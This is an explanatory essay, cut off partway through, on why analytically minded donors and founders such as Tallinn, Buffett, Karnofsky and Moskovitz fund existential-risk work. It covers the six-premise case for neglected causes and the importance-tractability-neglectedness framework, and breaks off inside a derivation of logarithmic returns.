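# Why analytically minded donors and founders fund work on existential risk

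## The argument in outline

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A small research field studies these risks and ways to reduce them. Some of its first large private donors were programmers, investors and company founders, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna also fund such work through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

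These donors reasoned about giving much as they would about investing, and tried to put the next dollar where the stakes were very large and few others were funding the work. The full argument has six steps and uses some terms that first need exact definitions.

### Terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they reach, how badly they harm each person, and how probable they are. An existential risk reaches everyone and allows no recovery. A conventional world war would be horrible and could reach most of the planet, but humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom excludes it. He includes outcomes in which people survive but their prospects are permanently stunted.

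An asteroid impact is a natural example. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or one chance in 5,000 per century, but one would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres across to kill everyone. A technological example is an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear and then kills most of the people who carry it. Bostrom pointed to an accident in Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans.

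Probability here means a best current judgement, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Bostrom therefore treats the first atomic explosion as an existential risk, since some of the bomb's builders worried at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

A *cause* is a problem area that a donor may choose to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* describes it as the field around a problem or opportunity, in which a funder has to build expertise and contacts before it can give well. Cancer research and tuberculosis research are two causes. The world spends over $80 billion a year on cancer research and about $800 million on tuberculosis research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (November 2025).

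*Marginal impact* is the good done by the next dollar or hour, given what others already spend. Emily Oehlsen, a managing director at Open Philanthropy, describes its health grants in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024). She reports that a year of preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child in several African countries, so $1,000 covers more than 150 children. If other donors have already paid for every child within reach, the next $1,000 covers none, even if the programme has a good record.

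*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. That is higher than the expected value of a project certain to save 80, even though the first project has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

### Two ways of choosing a cause

In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote that most large foundations start with a cause the founder or president feels strongly about, and that their staff then talk to people in the field, draw up a strategy, find organisations to fund and check on their work. GiveWell thought the later steps sensible, but objected that foundations choose the cause "from the heart", without systematic review. It guessed that this choice accounts for most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do, but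 called this a working hypothesis and had not yet measured anything.

Oehlsen cites a count of 157,064 foundations in 23 countries that together give away more than $150 billion a year, and writes that many of them follow their founders' prior commitments to an issue, a place or an institution.

Smaller donors seem to behave in a similar way. Beth Breeze interviewed 60 committed British donors by telephone in 2009 for *How donors choose charities* (2013). They consistently said that charity is for needy people, but when she asked what they supported and why, they often didn't mention need. They gave to organisations that suited their tastes, people they felt some affinity with and causes that had touched their own lives, and much of their giving continued out of inertia. One man said he picks charities at random with a pin, and another tends to respond to appeals that arrive on his birthday.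 Breeze recruited her interviewees from holders of charity accounts, who are older and richer than the average Briton, so the interviews are better evidence of how donors reason than of how common each habit is.

Figures for wealthy Americans point the same way, though less clearly than they first appear to. Merrill's *Navigating change with purpose*, which draws on Bank of America's 2025 survey of philanthropy, reports that 68% of affluent donors choose causes based on their personal values or beliefs, and 57% based on interest in particular issues. The survey covered 1,514 households with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or an income of at least $200,000, according to Stet News' *5 takeaways about rich, charitable donors* (2025). But "personal values" is a broad category that would include both a donor whose chief value is to help as many people as possible and one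 who gives to his old school.

The alternative is to compare causes before committing to any. Oehlsen compares malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa with childhood cancer treatment in the United States. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under the age of 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries together. Malaria prevention is also far cheaper per child. A funder who wants to save children's lives would start with the best opportunities in malaria, then fund the next best, and move to cancer treatment only when another dollar would save as many lives there. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is big enough to reach that point.

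She also considers an obvious objection, that cancer treatment may prevent a certain death while malaria medicine prevents a small chance of one. She responds by refining the comparison to estimate the change in each child's probability of survival, and to count years of life where life expectancies differ.

Comparing causes on this scale takes a lot of work. Coefficient Giving has examined hundreds of possible causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. Its staff start with some background reading and a few conversations with experts, and investigate further only if a cause looks strong on some mix of importance (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and tractability (how easily extra resources would solve it).

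There is also a case for choosing causes by personal attachment. The University of Kent's *How Donors Choose Charities* (2010), a blog post on Breeze's research, points out that giving differs from paying tax because donors are free to support what they care about. Coefficient Giving concedes that people without a personal connection to a cause might give much less, or nothing. Some critics of the comparative approach expect that people who pick a cause by calculation will never fully commit to it.

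Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, replied to those critics in *Excited altruism*, an August 2013 post on GiveWell's blog. He wrote that he isn't suppressing a passion for some other cause. He is excited by looking for problems that others under-invest in, and would find it hard to stay interested in a cause if he thought he could do more good elsewhere. One reader disagreed, commenting that he gets far more satisfaction from helping someone in person, and that for him sending money to strangers abroad is plainly reason overriding emotion. Karnofsky acknowledged that his values are probably unusual. His reply shows that a donor can compare causes and still feel enthusiasm, but not that most donors would.

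The comparative approach now has a movement behind it, effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Seventeen people involved in setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford chose the name by vote on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) by the philosopher William MacAskill, who was one of them. *What's Effective Altruism?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) traces part of the movement's inspiration to the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued since the 1970s for an obligation to help people in extreme poverty. Effective altruists work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as on existential risk.

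### The six steps

A donor who compares causes still needs reasons to rank existential risk above malaria or cancer. The argument for doing so runs as follows.

1. A donor should seek the most good per extra dollar.
2. Returns fall as money arrives, so neglected problems offer more.
3. Existential risk has very large stakes.
4. Others neglect it for reasons that have little to do with its merits.
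5. Money can reduce it.
6. So an impartial donor should look there first.

Jaan Tallinn makes this argument in a few lines in *Existential Risk*. He starts from consequentialism, the view that the best action is the one with the best consequences, and ends with the areas where he expects his marginal impact to be highest.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, but it covers only money the donor has already decided to give, not how much to give. It is also more demanding than effective altruism as MacAskill defines it. He defines effective altruism as two projects, finding out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and then acting on the findings, and he deliberately leaves out duties. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted the definition not to mention sacrifice and 70% wanted it to make no moral claims. Under his definition, someone can take part with some of their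 money and give the rest to a charity they love without breaking any rule. Premise 1 rules this out because it applies to everything the donor gives.

The claim that funding has diminishing returns, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before, is an economic claim about spending in any field, not just work on extinction. Oehlsen includes a hedged version among the four assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's health grants, saying that most causes show diminishing returns, especially for money from a single source.

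Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly moral. How probable a catastrophe is, and how many people it would kill or prevent from ever living, are questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them precisely. How much those unlived lives should count is a moral question, and impartiality in the ordinary sense does not settle it. MacAskill's formal statement of impartiality compares only worlds that contain exactly the same people. It holds that two such worlds are equally good if each person in one can be paired with a person in the other who is equally well off. Extinction changes who will ever exist, so the rule does not apply. A donor can therefore count everyone alive equally and still have to decide how much future generations should count.

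Premise 4 is empirical and has two parts. The first is how much governments, companies and other donors spend on the problem, and the second is why they don't spend more. Funding may be low because well-informed people looked at the problem and judged that money would achieve little, so the argument works only if the shortage has some other explanation. Bostrom suggested a few in 2002, among them that many of the gravest risks come from technologies that do not yet exist and that people dislike thinking about a depressing subject. In 2012, GiveWell asked for a similar explanation for every cause, a clear account of why customers, voters or local charities would not bring about the change themselves.

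The claim that money can reduce the risk is empirical. It is true only if there are people to hire and projects to fund, and if their work would make a catastrophe less likely. Such claims are difficult to judge in any cause. Coefficient Giving writes that tractability is hard to assess even over the medium term, and that it now gives the criterion somewhat less weight than it did in its early years.

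The conclusion is only about where a donor should look first, and it leaves open whether any particular grant is worth making. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may not follow, because most of the premises are matters of degree. If existential risk had a hundred times the stakes of another cause, but a dollar did a thousandth as much to solve it, the other cause would be the better use of money.

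A donor can accept only part of this argument. One who cares most about the hospital that treated her father rejects premise 1, so the other premises give her no reason to donate elsewhere. One who accepts the first two premises but doubts that money can do anything about extinction will look for other neglected problems. Lead poisoning is a good candidate, and the case for funding work on it doesn't depend on any premise about the long-run future. By Coefficient Giving's figures, it causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet before 2024 it attracted only about $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, a hundredth of what several diseases with a similar burden received. Coefficient Giving then launched a fund for it, which paid out $42 million in its first year.

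The same funder also followed the argument to its conclusion. In 2016, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence a high priority because it judged their combination of importance, neglectedness and tractability to be outstanding.

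## How the early funders applied it

Ted Turner and Warren Buffett were funding work on nuclear risk a decade before effective altruism had a name. The donors who followed them came mostly from the technology industry and mainly funded work on artificial intelligence (AI). They relied on the six premises to very different degrees.

### Ted Turner and Warren Buffett

Turner, who founded the news channel CNN, became interested in the subject in 2000, when he watched a report on the American programme *60 Minutes II* about the thousands of nuclear weapons still in service long after the Cold War. According to *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he then telephoned Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Charles Curtis, a former senior official at the US Department of Energy. Their conversation led to the creation of NTI, a foundation that works to reduce the dangers of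 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Turner and Nunn announced the foundation in Washington on 8 January 2001, with $250 million to spend over five years. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) records the reasons each man gave. Turner said he had assumed that the danger of annihilation ended with the Cold War, but the United States and Russia still kept nearly 3,000 weapons each on high alert, and an accidental exchange was possible. Nunn saw a gap between the threat and the response. He called $50 million a year "small potatoes" compared with the problem, but thought a foundation could still fill niches and act as a catalyst.

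In 2002, NTI put $5 million towards a US government operation to remove 100 pounds of highly enriched uranium, enough for two weapons, from a poorly secured site in Serbia. Nunn wanted to keep the material out of reach of terrorists and to show governments what they could do elsewhere.

Turner doesn't seem to have compared nuclear risk with other causes. He had already pledged $1 billion to support the United Nations in 1997, which the United Nations Foundation (2026) describes as the largest individual philanthropic gift up to that time. NTI's account of him stresses his belief that people should act on hard problems even when the odds are uncertain. He was motivated mainly by the size of the danger, whereas a donor who ranked causes by tractability would count a problem's difficulty against it.

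Ted Turner's pledge was in shares of AOL Time Warner. By October 2002 they had lost nearly 80% of their value, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002). A $250 million holding would have shrunk to about $50 million. NTI had spent about $37 million and was short of cash.

Buffett, the investor who built Berkshire Hathaway, joined as an adviser that month and promised $2.5 million over five years. In NTI's *Warren Buffett Joins as Adviser to Board of Directors*, he said that these weapons were the greatest danger facing the world, that the world had not committed the resources needed to deal with them, and that NTI had shown how private money could get governments to do more. These three claims are premises 3, 4 and 5, although the danger he had in mind was smaller than extinction.

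Buffett had believed in the danger for decades without giving money to reduce it. In March 1999 he told the broadcaster Ted Koppel that the spread of nuclear knowledge was mankind's number one problem, but that he did not know how to attack it with money. He expected his fortune to keep growing and planned to leave it to charities when he died. In a 2005 interview, published by NTI as *ABC's Nightline with Ted Koppel Regarding Last Best Chance*, Koppel asked him what had changed. Buffett said he wanted to support Nunn, who had committed his time and energy to the problem.

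He also gave Koppel some arithmetic. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10% a year. The chance of one safe year is then 0.9, and the chance of 50 safe years in a row is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about half of one per cent. If the yearly risk falls to 1%, the chance of 50 safe years is 0.99^50, about 61%, which Buffett gave as 60%.

For a donor, cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point is worth far more if the risk is already low, or if other people are going to lower it too. Cutting it from 10% to 9% raises the chance of 50 safe years from 0.5% to only 0.9%, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the chance from 36% to 61%.

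Buffett offered the 10% as a supposition, not an estimate, and the calculation assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. For someone who thinks yearly risks of 10% and 1% are equally likely, the chance of 50 safe years is the average of 0.5% and 61%, or roughly 30%. Compounding the average risk of 5.5% would wrongly give about 6%. Each safe year is also some evidence for the lower risk.

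Buffett's example was a 10-kiloton bomb in midtown Manhattan that might kill 500,000 people. Humanity would survive that, so it was not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, and Buffett's reasoning needed no premise about future generations. He told Koppel that prevention was properly a job for governments, which were spending "a pittance" on it, and that buying up the loose nuclear material of the former Soviet Union might cost tens of billions of dollars. His own gifts couldn't cover that, but they could give Nunn a platform from which to press governments to pay for it.

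The largest of those gifts was for a fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for reactors. A country that can rely on buying fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Nunn told BuzzFeed News (*The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*) that he called Buffett from Vienna in March 2005 to ask for the money, and that Buffett agreed on condition that others put in two dollars for each of his. NTI announced the $50 million pledge in September 2006. Within two years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had to approve the reserve, and its member states had to contribute $100 million or the equivalent in uranium.

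Meeting the conditions of Buffett's pledge took about twice as long as its terms allowed. NTI's *A "Breakthrough" in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* reports that the IAEA board's approval of the fuel bank in 2010 fulfilled them. The bank, which NTI had helped to pay for, opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. The matching terms made Buffett's money look three times as large, but whether they raised his marginal impact depends on what the governments would otherwise have done with their $100 million.

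### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005, but he went on working there until a 2009 lawsuit put him and the company on opposite sides and kept him from much of his daily work. In a 2015 interview with the online magazine Edge, he recalled using the time to look for other important problems and discovering existential risk through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California. Yudkowsky argued that powerful AI would not turn out well by default, and that people would have to work to make it safe.

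Fortune (2020) instead traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind. His own account is more likely to be right, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010, and by then he had already met Yudkowsky.

Tallinn tested Yudkowsky's arguments as he would a program. Programmers are often certain that their code will work, then watch it fail, and fail again after they fix the mistake. Tallinn thinks this experience taught him humility and what it means to specify a thought completely. He applied both lessons to the arguments of people at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that Yudkowsky had helped to found and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He looked for bugs, such as a metaphor that treated two different things as the same, and if he found none he gave the conclusion some probability.

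The idea that persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine that can design better machines could improve itself repeatedly, until people could no longer turn it off.

The comparison with debugging is imperfect because a faulty program usually fails when someone runs it, but nobody can run an argument about a machine that does not exist. Finding no bug in the argument is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than a successful run is for a program. Tallinn partly allowed for this by assigning probabilities, and by 2018 he had spread them over several competing accounts of how AI might go wrong. He said then that he missed the days when there was one fairly crisp idea.

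In the Edge interview, he also explained why he chose this problem over others. He thought inequality and global warming were clearly very important, but that he couldn't make a significant difference to either. Existential risk was a "massively underappreciated topic", and he saw straight away what he could add.

Tallinn's first contribution was mostly his reputation. He put the arguments into his own words and used his standing as a Skype engineer to get people to listen to them. According to Tallinn, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments many times, but began to take them seriously only when somebody known for practical work in software took them seriously too. Marginal reasoning applies here to reputation instead of money. The field had people with arguments but hardly anyone whom outsiders would listen to, so a well-known supporter probably helped more than a donation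 would have.

Tallinn then helped found two institutes whose standing could make the subject more credible. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, with Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The other was the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, led by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tallinn wanted both institutes to produce more work like LA-602, the Manhattan Project's report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

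He started with small seed grants to people who seemed capable and shared his aim of reducing existential risk, and gave them more if they stayed and became productive. Over about ten years he supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects. Nearly all were non-profits, because he thinks an organisation that tries to both do good and make a profit will do neither as well as it could.

Tallinn decided to give faster from 2017 on. He saw a significant probability that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he had held back worthless. Buffett had a good reason to wait as long as his investments kept compounding, but Tallinn's view of the risk meant that this reason didn't apply to him.

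*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* sets out his public commitment to giving for 2020 to 2024. For 2024, he pledged 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reports that his donations that year funded $51 million of grants and another $2 million of administration and software. He had also promised at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving.

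When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest of his money before powerful AI arrives, he replied that he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on. Though he is one of the cause's largest donors and is confident that the problem is large, he is much less sure that more money would reduce it.

### Peter Thiel

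Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, backed the Singularity Institute before Tallinn had heard of it. In 2006 he offered $100,000 to match donations, and his later gifts took his total past $1 million. He also spoke at the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014, which made it easy to assume he was the same kind of donor as Tallinn.

His approach to investment encouraged that impression. In *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups written with Blake Masters, Thiel tells founders to look for an important truth that few other people accept. He adds that the best problems to work on are often the ones nobody else is trying to solve, which resembles effective altruists' argument for working on neglected problems.

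But a contrarian bets that most people are wrong, while a donor who follows the six steps only needs them to be spending their money elsewhere, and will keep giving to a popular cause as long as the next dollar does more there than anywhere else. Thiel seems closer to the contrarian, because his other projects look more like unpopular bets on the future than choices from a ranking of ways to help people. His foundation paid students to leave university and start companies, and he put money into research on ageing and into floating settlements beyond the control of governments.

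Thiel also disagreed about where the danger lies. *Zero to One* ends with a discussion of human extinction, which he describes as a possible result of stagnation. On this view, slowing technology down is itself a risk, because without new technology people compete harder for the same resources, competition turns into conflict, and a global conflict could kill everyone.

By 2025 he had broken with the cause completely. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he used the Christian figure of the Antichrist to warn that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government in exchange for safety. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he named Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded, among the people who worried him.

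So Thiel shared at most part of Tallinn's argument. Both saw large stakes in technology and liked problems that others overlooked. But there is little sign that Thiel ever accepted premise 1, and he seems never to have concluded that an impartial donor should look to existential risk first. An essay he wrote on markets and catastrophe shows that he took the possibility of disaster seriously, but not that he thought charity should prevent it.

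### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. Like Tallinn, he had invested early in DeepMind, and Fortune traces his concern to that experience and to Bostrom's influence. In August 2014 he had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and written that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. When the institute announced his gift, he said leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them.

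These reasons cover the stakes and expert opinion, but not how much others were spending, what the next dollar would do or why AI should come before other causes. Musk may have worked through those points in private, but his public statements suggest he found an argument convincing and was reassured that qualified people took it seriously.

Tallinn credits Musk with a more demanding standard, which is to reason from first principles. In the Edge interview, he recalls Musk contrasting this slow method, which most people avoid, with reasoning by analogy, which is quick and imprecise. Tallinn says nobody can send a rocket to the moon by imagining how a rocket would feel; somebody has to do the calculations. He thinks existential risks also require calculation because they have never happened before. Musk's stated reasons for the 2015 gift include no such calculation.

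### Holden Karnofsky, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz

Musk had treated support from researchers as a reason to give, but Holden Karnofsky had for several years seen no such support and counted that against giving. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is his account of how his view changed. It dates from 2016, after the organisation had decided to fund the field, so it defends a decision already made. But it is unusually detailed, and it quotes a note from June 2014 that shows his view had partly changed by then.

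Karnofsky first heard about the risks of AI in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, and found the subject fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible in principle, and that there was no reason to expect it to share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who supported it. He found few people with relevant expertise, and many others thought it silly. He assumed that there was usually a reason when an idea had so little acceptance, and that the right experts would have strong counterarguments.

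Many of the MIRI supporters he met made matters worse by arguing that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He rejected this type of reasoning, and MIRI itself opposed it. MIRI's staff also seemed to think there was a real possibility that they would build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

In early 2011 GiveWell's staff began thinking about good ideas they had no way to assess. GiveWell recommended charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and scalable, which ruled out most research and nearly all attempts to prevent something that had never happened. In September they announced GiveWell Labs to look at such ideas. It later became Open Philanthropy.

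Karnofsky was getting more questions about donations to MIRI, and in 2012 he published a long case against donating. One of his main objections was about the difference between tools and agents. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a map program suggests a route without driving the car. An agent acts by itself to achieve a goal. MIRI assumed that dangerous AI systems would be agents, and none of its supporters could explain to Karnofsky's satisfaction why people wouldn't build tools instead. His friends in technical jobs often found his view intuitive, and he suspected that experts who ignored MIRI had the same argument in mind. He also pointed to MIRI's lack of impressive achievements and endorsements.

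He began to change his mind when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on AI and machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation and talked to several researchers. By June he was asking whether the field was inactive because it was justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or whether action might help despite the inactivity. He guessed the second.

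The publication of *Superintelligence* then brought what Karnofsky describes as the most dramatic change. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected people in AI to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that making an AI system's objectives match human values was a problem, known as value alignment. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and did not find them compelling. He saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. His friends gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which made it very unlikely that those colleagues had been withholding a rebuttal.

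A conference on AI risk in early 2015 confirmed this for Karnofsky. The open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, and Karnofsky did not treat it as one. But after hearing reports of the discussions, he concluded that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong. His new explanation was that no field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and had no bearing on anything computer scientists needed to solve soon.

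He also gives smaller reasons. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, made it harder than he had expected to see how a system reaches its answers. MIRI had become better run, and he had come to trust effective altruists more, partly because the causes that excited them, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, kept doing well under Open Philanthropy's own criteria.

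He had also changed his mind about what successful projects look like. In 2007 he believed that people achieve things by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting it many times, and no one can do that with extinction. But when GiveWell Labs reviewed 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, many had involved little such feedback and had ended up close to the original plan. He came to see some room for projects that rest mainly on reasoning, though he still thought their supporters undervalued feedback.

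Karnofsky's account is limited as evidence for the cause, because most of it concerns why researchers were silent and rather little concerns AI. In 2012 he took their silence to mean that they had an answer, but by 2015 he took it to mean that they had not thought about the problem. The second reading is better supported, because he had talked to researchers and watched how the field responded to a prominent book. Still, the lack of a good rebuttal doesn't make an argument true. He calls his reasons "far from conclusive" and says that a reader who shared his old position and kept it would not necessarily be unreasonable. He also lists his changing social circle as a relatively minor factor. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had come from Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had joined Open Philanthropy.

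Even after Karnofsky came to believe in the risk, he did not immediately recommend funding work on it. The events that had convinced him, including the open letter and Musk's $10 million gift, might have convinced other donors too, and then the field would no longer be neglected. Of these funders, Karnofsky gives the clearest example of applying premise 4 to a decision, since he treated another donor's gift as a possible reason not to fund the field himself.

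During 2015 Karnofsky's team studied the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, decided to contribute, and then hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. Karnofsky also changed his estimate of how soon transformative AI might arrive. These developments made the cause more appealing to him, and the decision to make it a high priority followed in 2016.

Tuna and Moskovitz funded this search for years before it led to much giving. At an event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky said that the organisation had spent its first few years, starting in 2012, building a framework and choosing areas. It reached a high level of giving only in 2016, when donors gave over $100 million on its recommendation, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities. The couple had accepted premise 1 in practice, because they paid people to compare causes before committing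 to one.

They also accepted considerable risk by relying on their staff's opinions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, writes that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to those of a few key people, including himself. He compares the organisation to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change the whole strategy.

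### Calculation, trust and hunches

Turner came closest to following a hunch. A television programme alarmed him and he made a phone call, while the reasoning about gaps and niches came from Nunn. Thiel followed a different kind of hunch, a general preference for ideas that most people dismiss. When he came to see the cause itself as a threat, he had no ranking of causes that gave him a reason to stay with it.

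Buffett calculated how a yearly risk adds up over 50 years, but he never estimated how much a million dollars to NTI would lower that risk. Neither Tallinn nor Karnofsky gives such an estimate for MIRI or any other group in their published reasons. Karnofsky's team came closest to calculation in a broader sense, by comparing many causes on the same criteria. Tallinn trusted an argument after trying hard to refute it. Musk trusted much the same argument and said that researchers' support was one reason.

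Several early funders dealt with premise 5, that money can reduce the risk, by finding a person to back. Buffett had considered nuclear weapons the world's biggest problem for years, but gave only when Nunn took it on. Tallinn gave seed money to capable people and waited to see who became productive. Tuna and Moskovitz relied on Karnofsky and his staff. Investors in young companies often do the same when they can't forecast sales. They eventually see whether a company makes money, but a donor trying to prevent extinction may never learn that they backed the wrong person.

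Neglect mattered most to Tallinn and Karnofsky. Tallinn chose existential risk over global warming because he thought one more person could make a difference there, and Karnofsky checked again how much funding the field had before he committed. Both assumed that an extra dollar does more in a field with few other donors.

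## Why a neglected problem might return more per dollar

Tallinn and Karnofsky relied on the second premise, that returns fall as a problem receives more money, so neglected problems offer more per dollar. Effective altruists usually support this premise with a framework that compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its mathematical form, the framework can imply that a dollar does 100 times as much good in one field as in another, but only if returns fall in a particular way.

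### The three factors

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *ITN framework* says that Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs. GiveWell's review of 2013 mentions a long explanation in May of why the staff had decided to compare causes, and Karnofsky's *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) appeared on May 30. In another 2013 post, GiveWell pointed out that a donor does not always have equally strong projects to choose from on two problems, so it would consider tractability and "room for more funding" (how much extra money the work can use well) alongside importance. By 2014 GiveWell was assessing causes on their importance, tractability and crowdedness, the opposite of neglectedness.

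In Karnofsky's version, a funder judges a cause on each factor and then weighs the answers without a formula. At the 2014 Effective Altruism Summit, Karnofsky and Peter Thiel both recommended causes that were valuable, neglected and tractable. The same tests suit an investor looking for an overlooked company, so Thiel's agreement doesn't show that he ranked causes as Karnofsky did.

The formula came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed in Oxford. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, worked out the expected benefit of a dollar spent on research and found that his result resembled the three factors. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, then spread a version of it under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each factor is a ratio:

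- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them gives

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

"% solved" and "% more resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done by one more dollar, or marginal impact.

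Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a disease, solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives, and 1% more money solves another 0.1% of it. Adding 1%, or $100,000, would solve 0.1% of the problem and save 100 lives, at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and the other assumptions stayed the same, adding 1% would cost $10 million and save the same 100 lives, at $100,000 each.

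Tractability here means how much progress follows from a given *percentage* increase in money, whereas most people would call a problem tractable if a given sum of money solved a lot of it. This measure fails for a problem that nobody works on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* proposes a simpler approach, in which tractability is the share of the problem solved per dollar and crowdedness is the number of dollars the problem already gets. A donor then uses crowdedness to judge how far along the curve of diminishing returns a field has moved, instead of multiplying by it as a separate factor.

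### Logarithmic returns

The hundredfold difference between the two diseases depends on tractability staying the same while spending rises from $10 million to $1 billion. This happens if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. If R is the money a field receives and k is a constant, then

progress = k ln R + a constant,

and the next dollar adds k/R. In the example, k is 10 percentage points, and each doubling solves about another 7% of the problem. The next dollar adds 10/10,000,000 of a percentage point in the smaller field and 10/1,000,000,000 in the larger one, which is a hundredth as much.

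The ratio of 100 applies only to small gifts. A grant of $10 million doubles the smaller field's funding and saves about 6,900 lives. In the larger field, it increases funding by 1% and saves about 100. The grant still saves about 70 times as many lives in the neglected field, but that field's advantage shrinks as its funding grows. A donor with enough money would keep funding it until both fields had the same funding and the next dollar did equal good in each.

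A more important or more tractable problem should have more funding than another before a donor becomes indifferent between them. If it is 100 times as important and equally tractable, it should have 100 times the funding. A field with $1 billion may therefore be as good a place for the next dollar as a field with $10 million. Donors can learn little from a spending total without some idea of how much good the money could do.

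### How good is the case for a logarithm?

Cotton-Barratt designed his model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Some other problems are difficult in a predictable way, like giving every child a laptop, which would be very expensive but which a competent planner could budget for.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. The problem stays unsolved until the total resources spent on it reach D, and is then completely solved. The donor doesn't know D, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggests that the donor should be no more than 30% confident that D lies between any given amount and ten times that amount.

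Someone this uncertain has beliefs that cover many orders of magnitude. As an approximation, Cotton-Barratt treats the beliefs as flat on a logarithmic scale. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that total spending of z solves the problem is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

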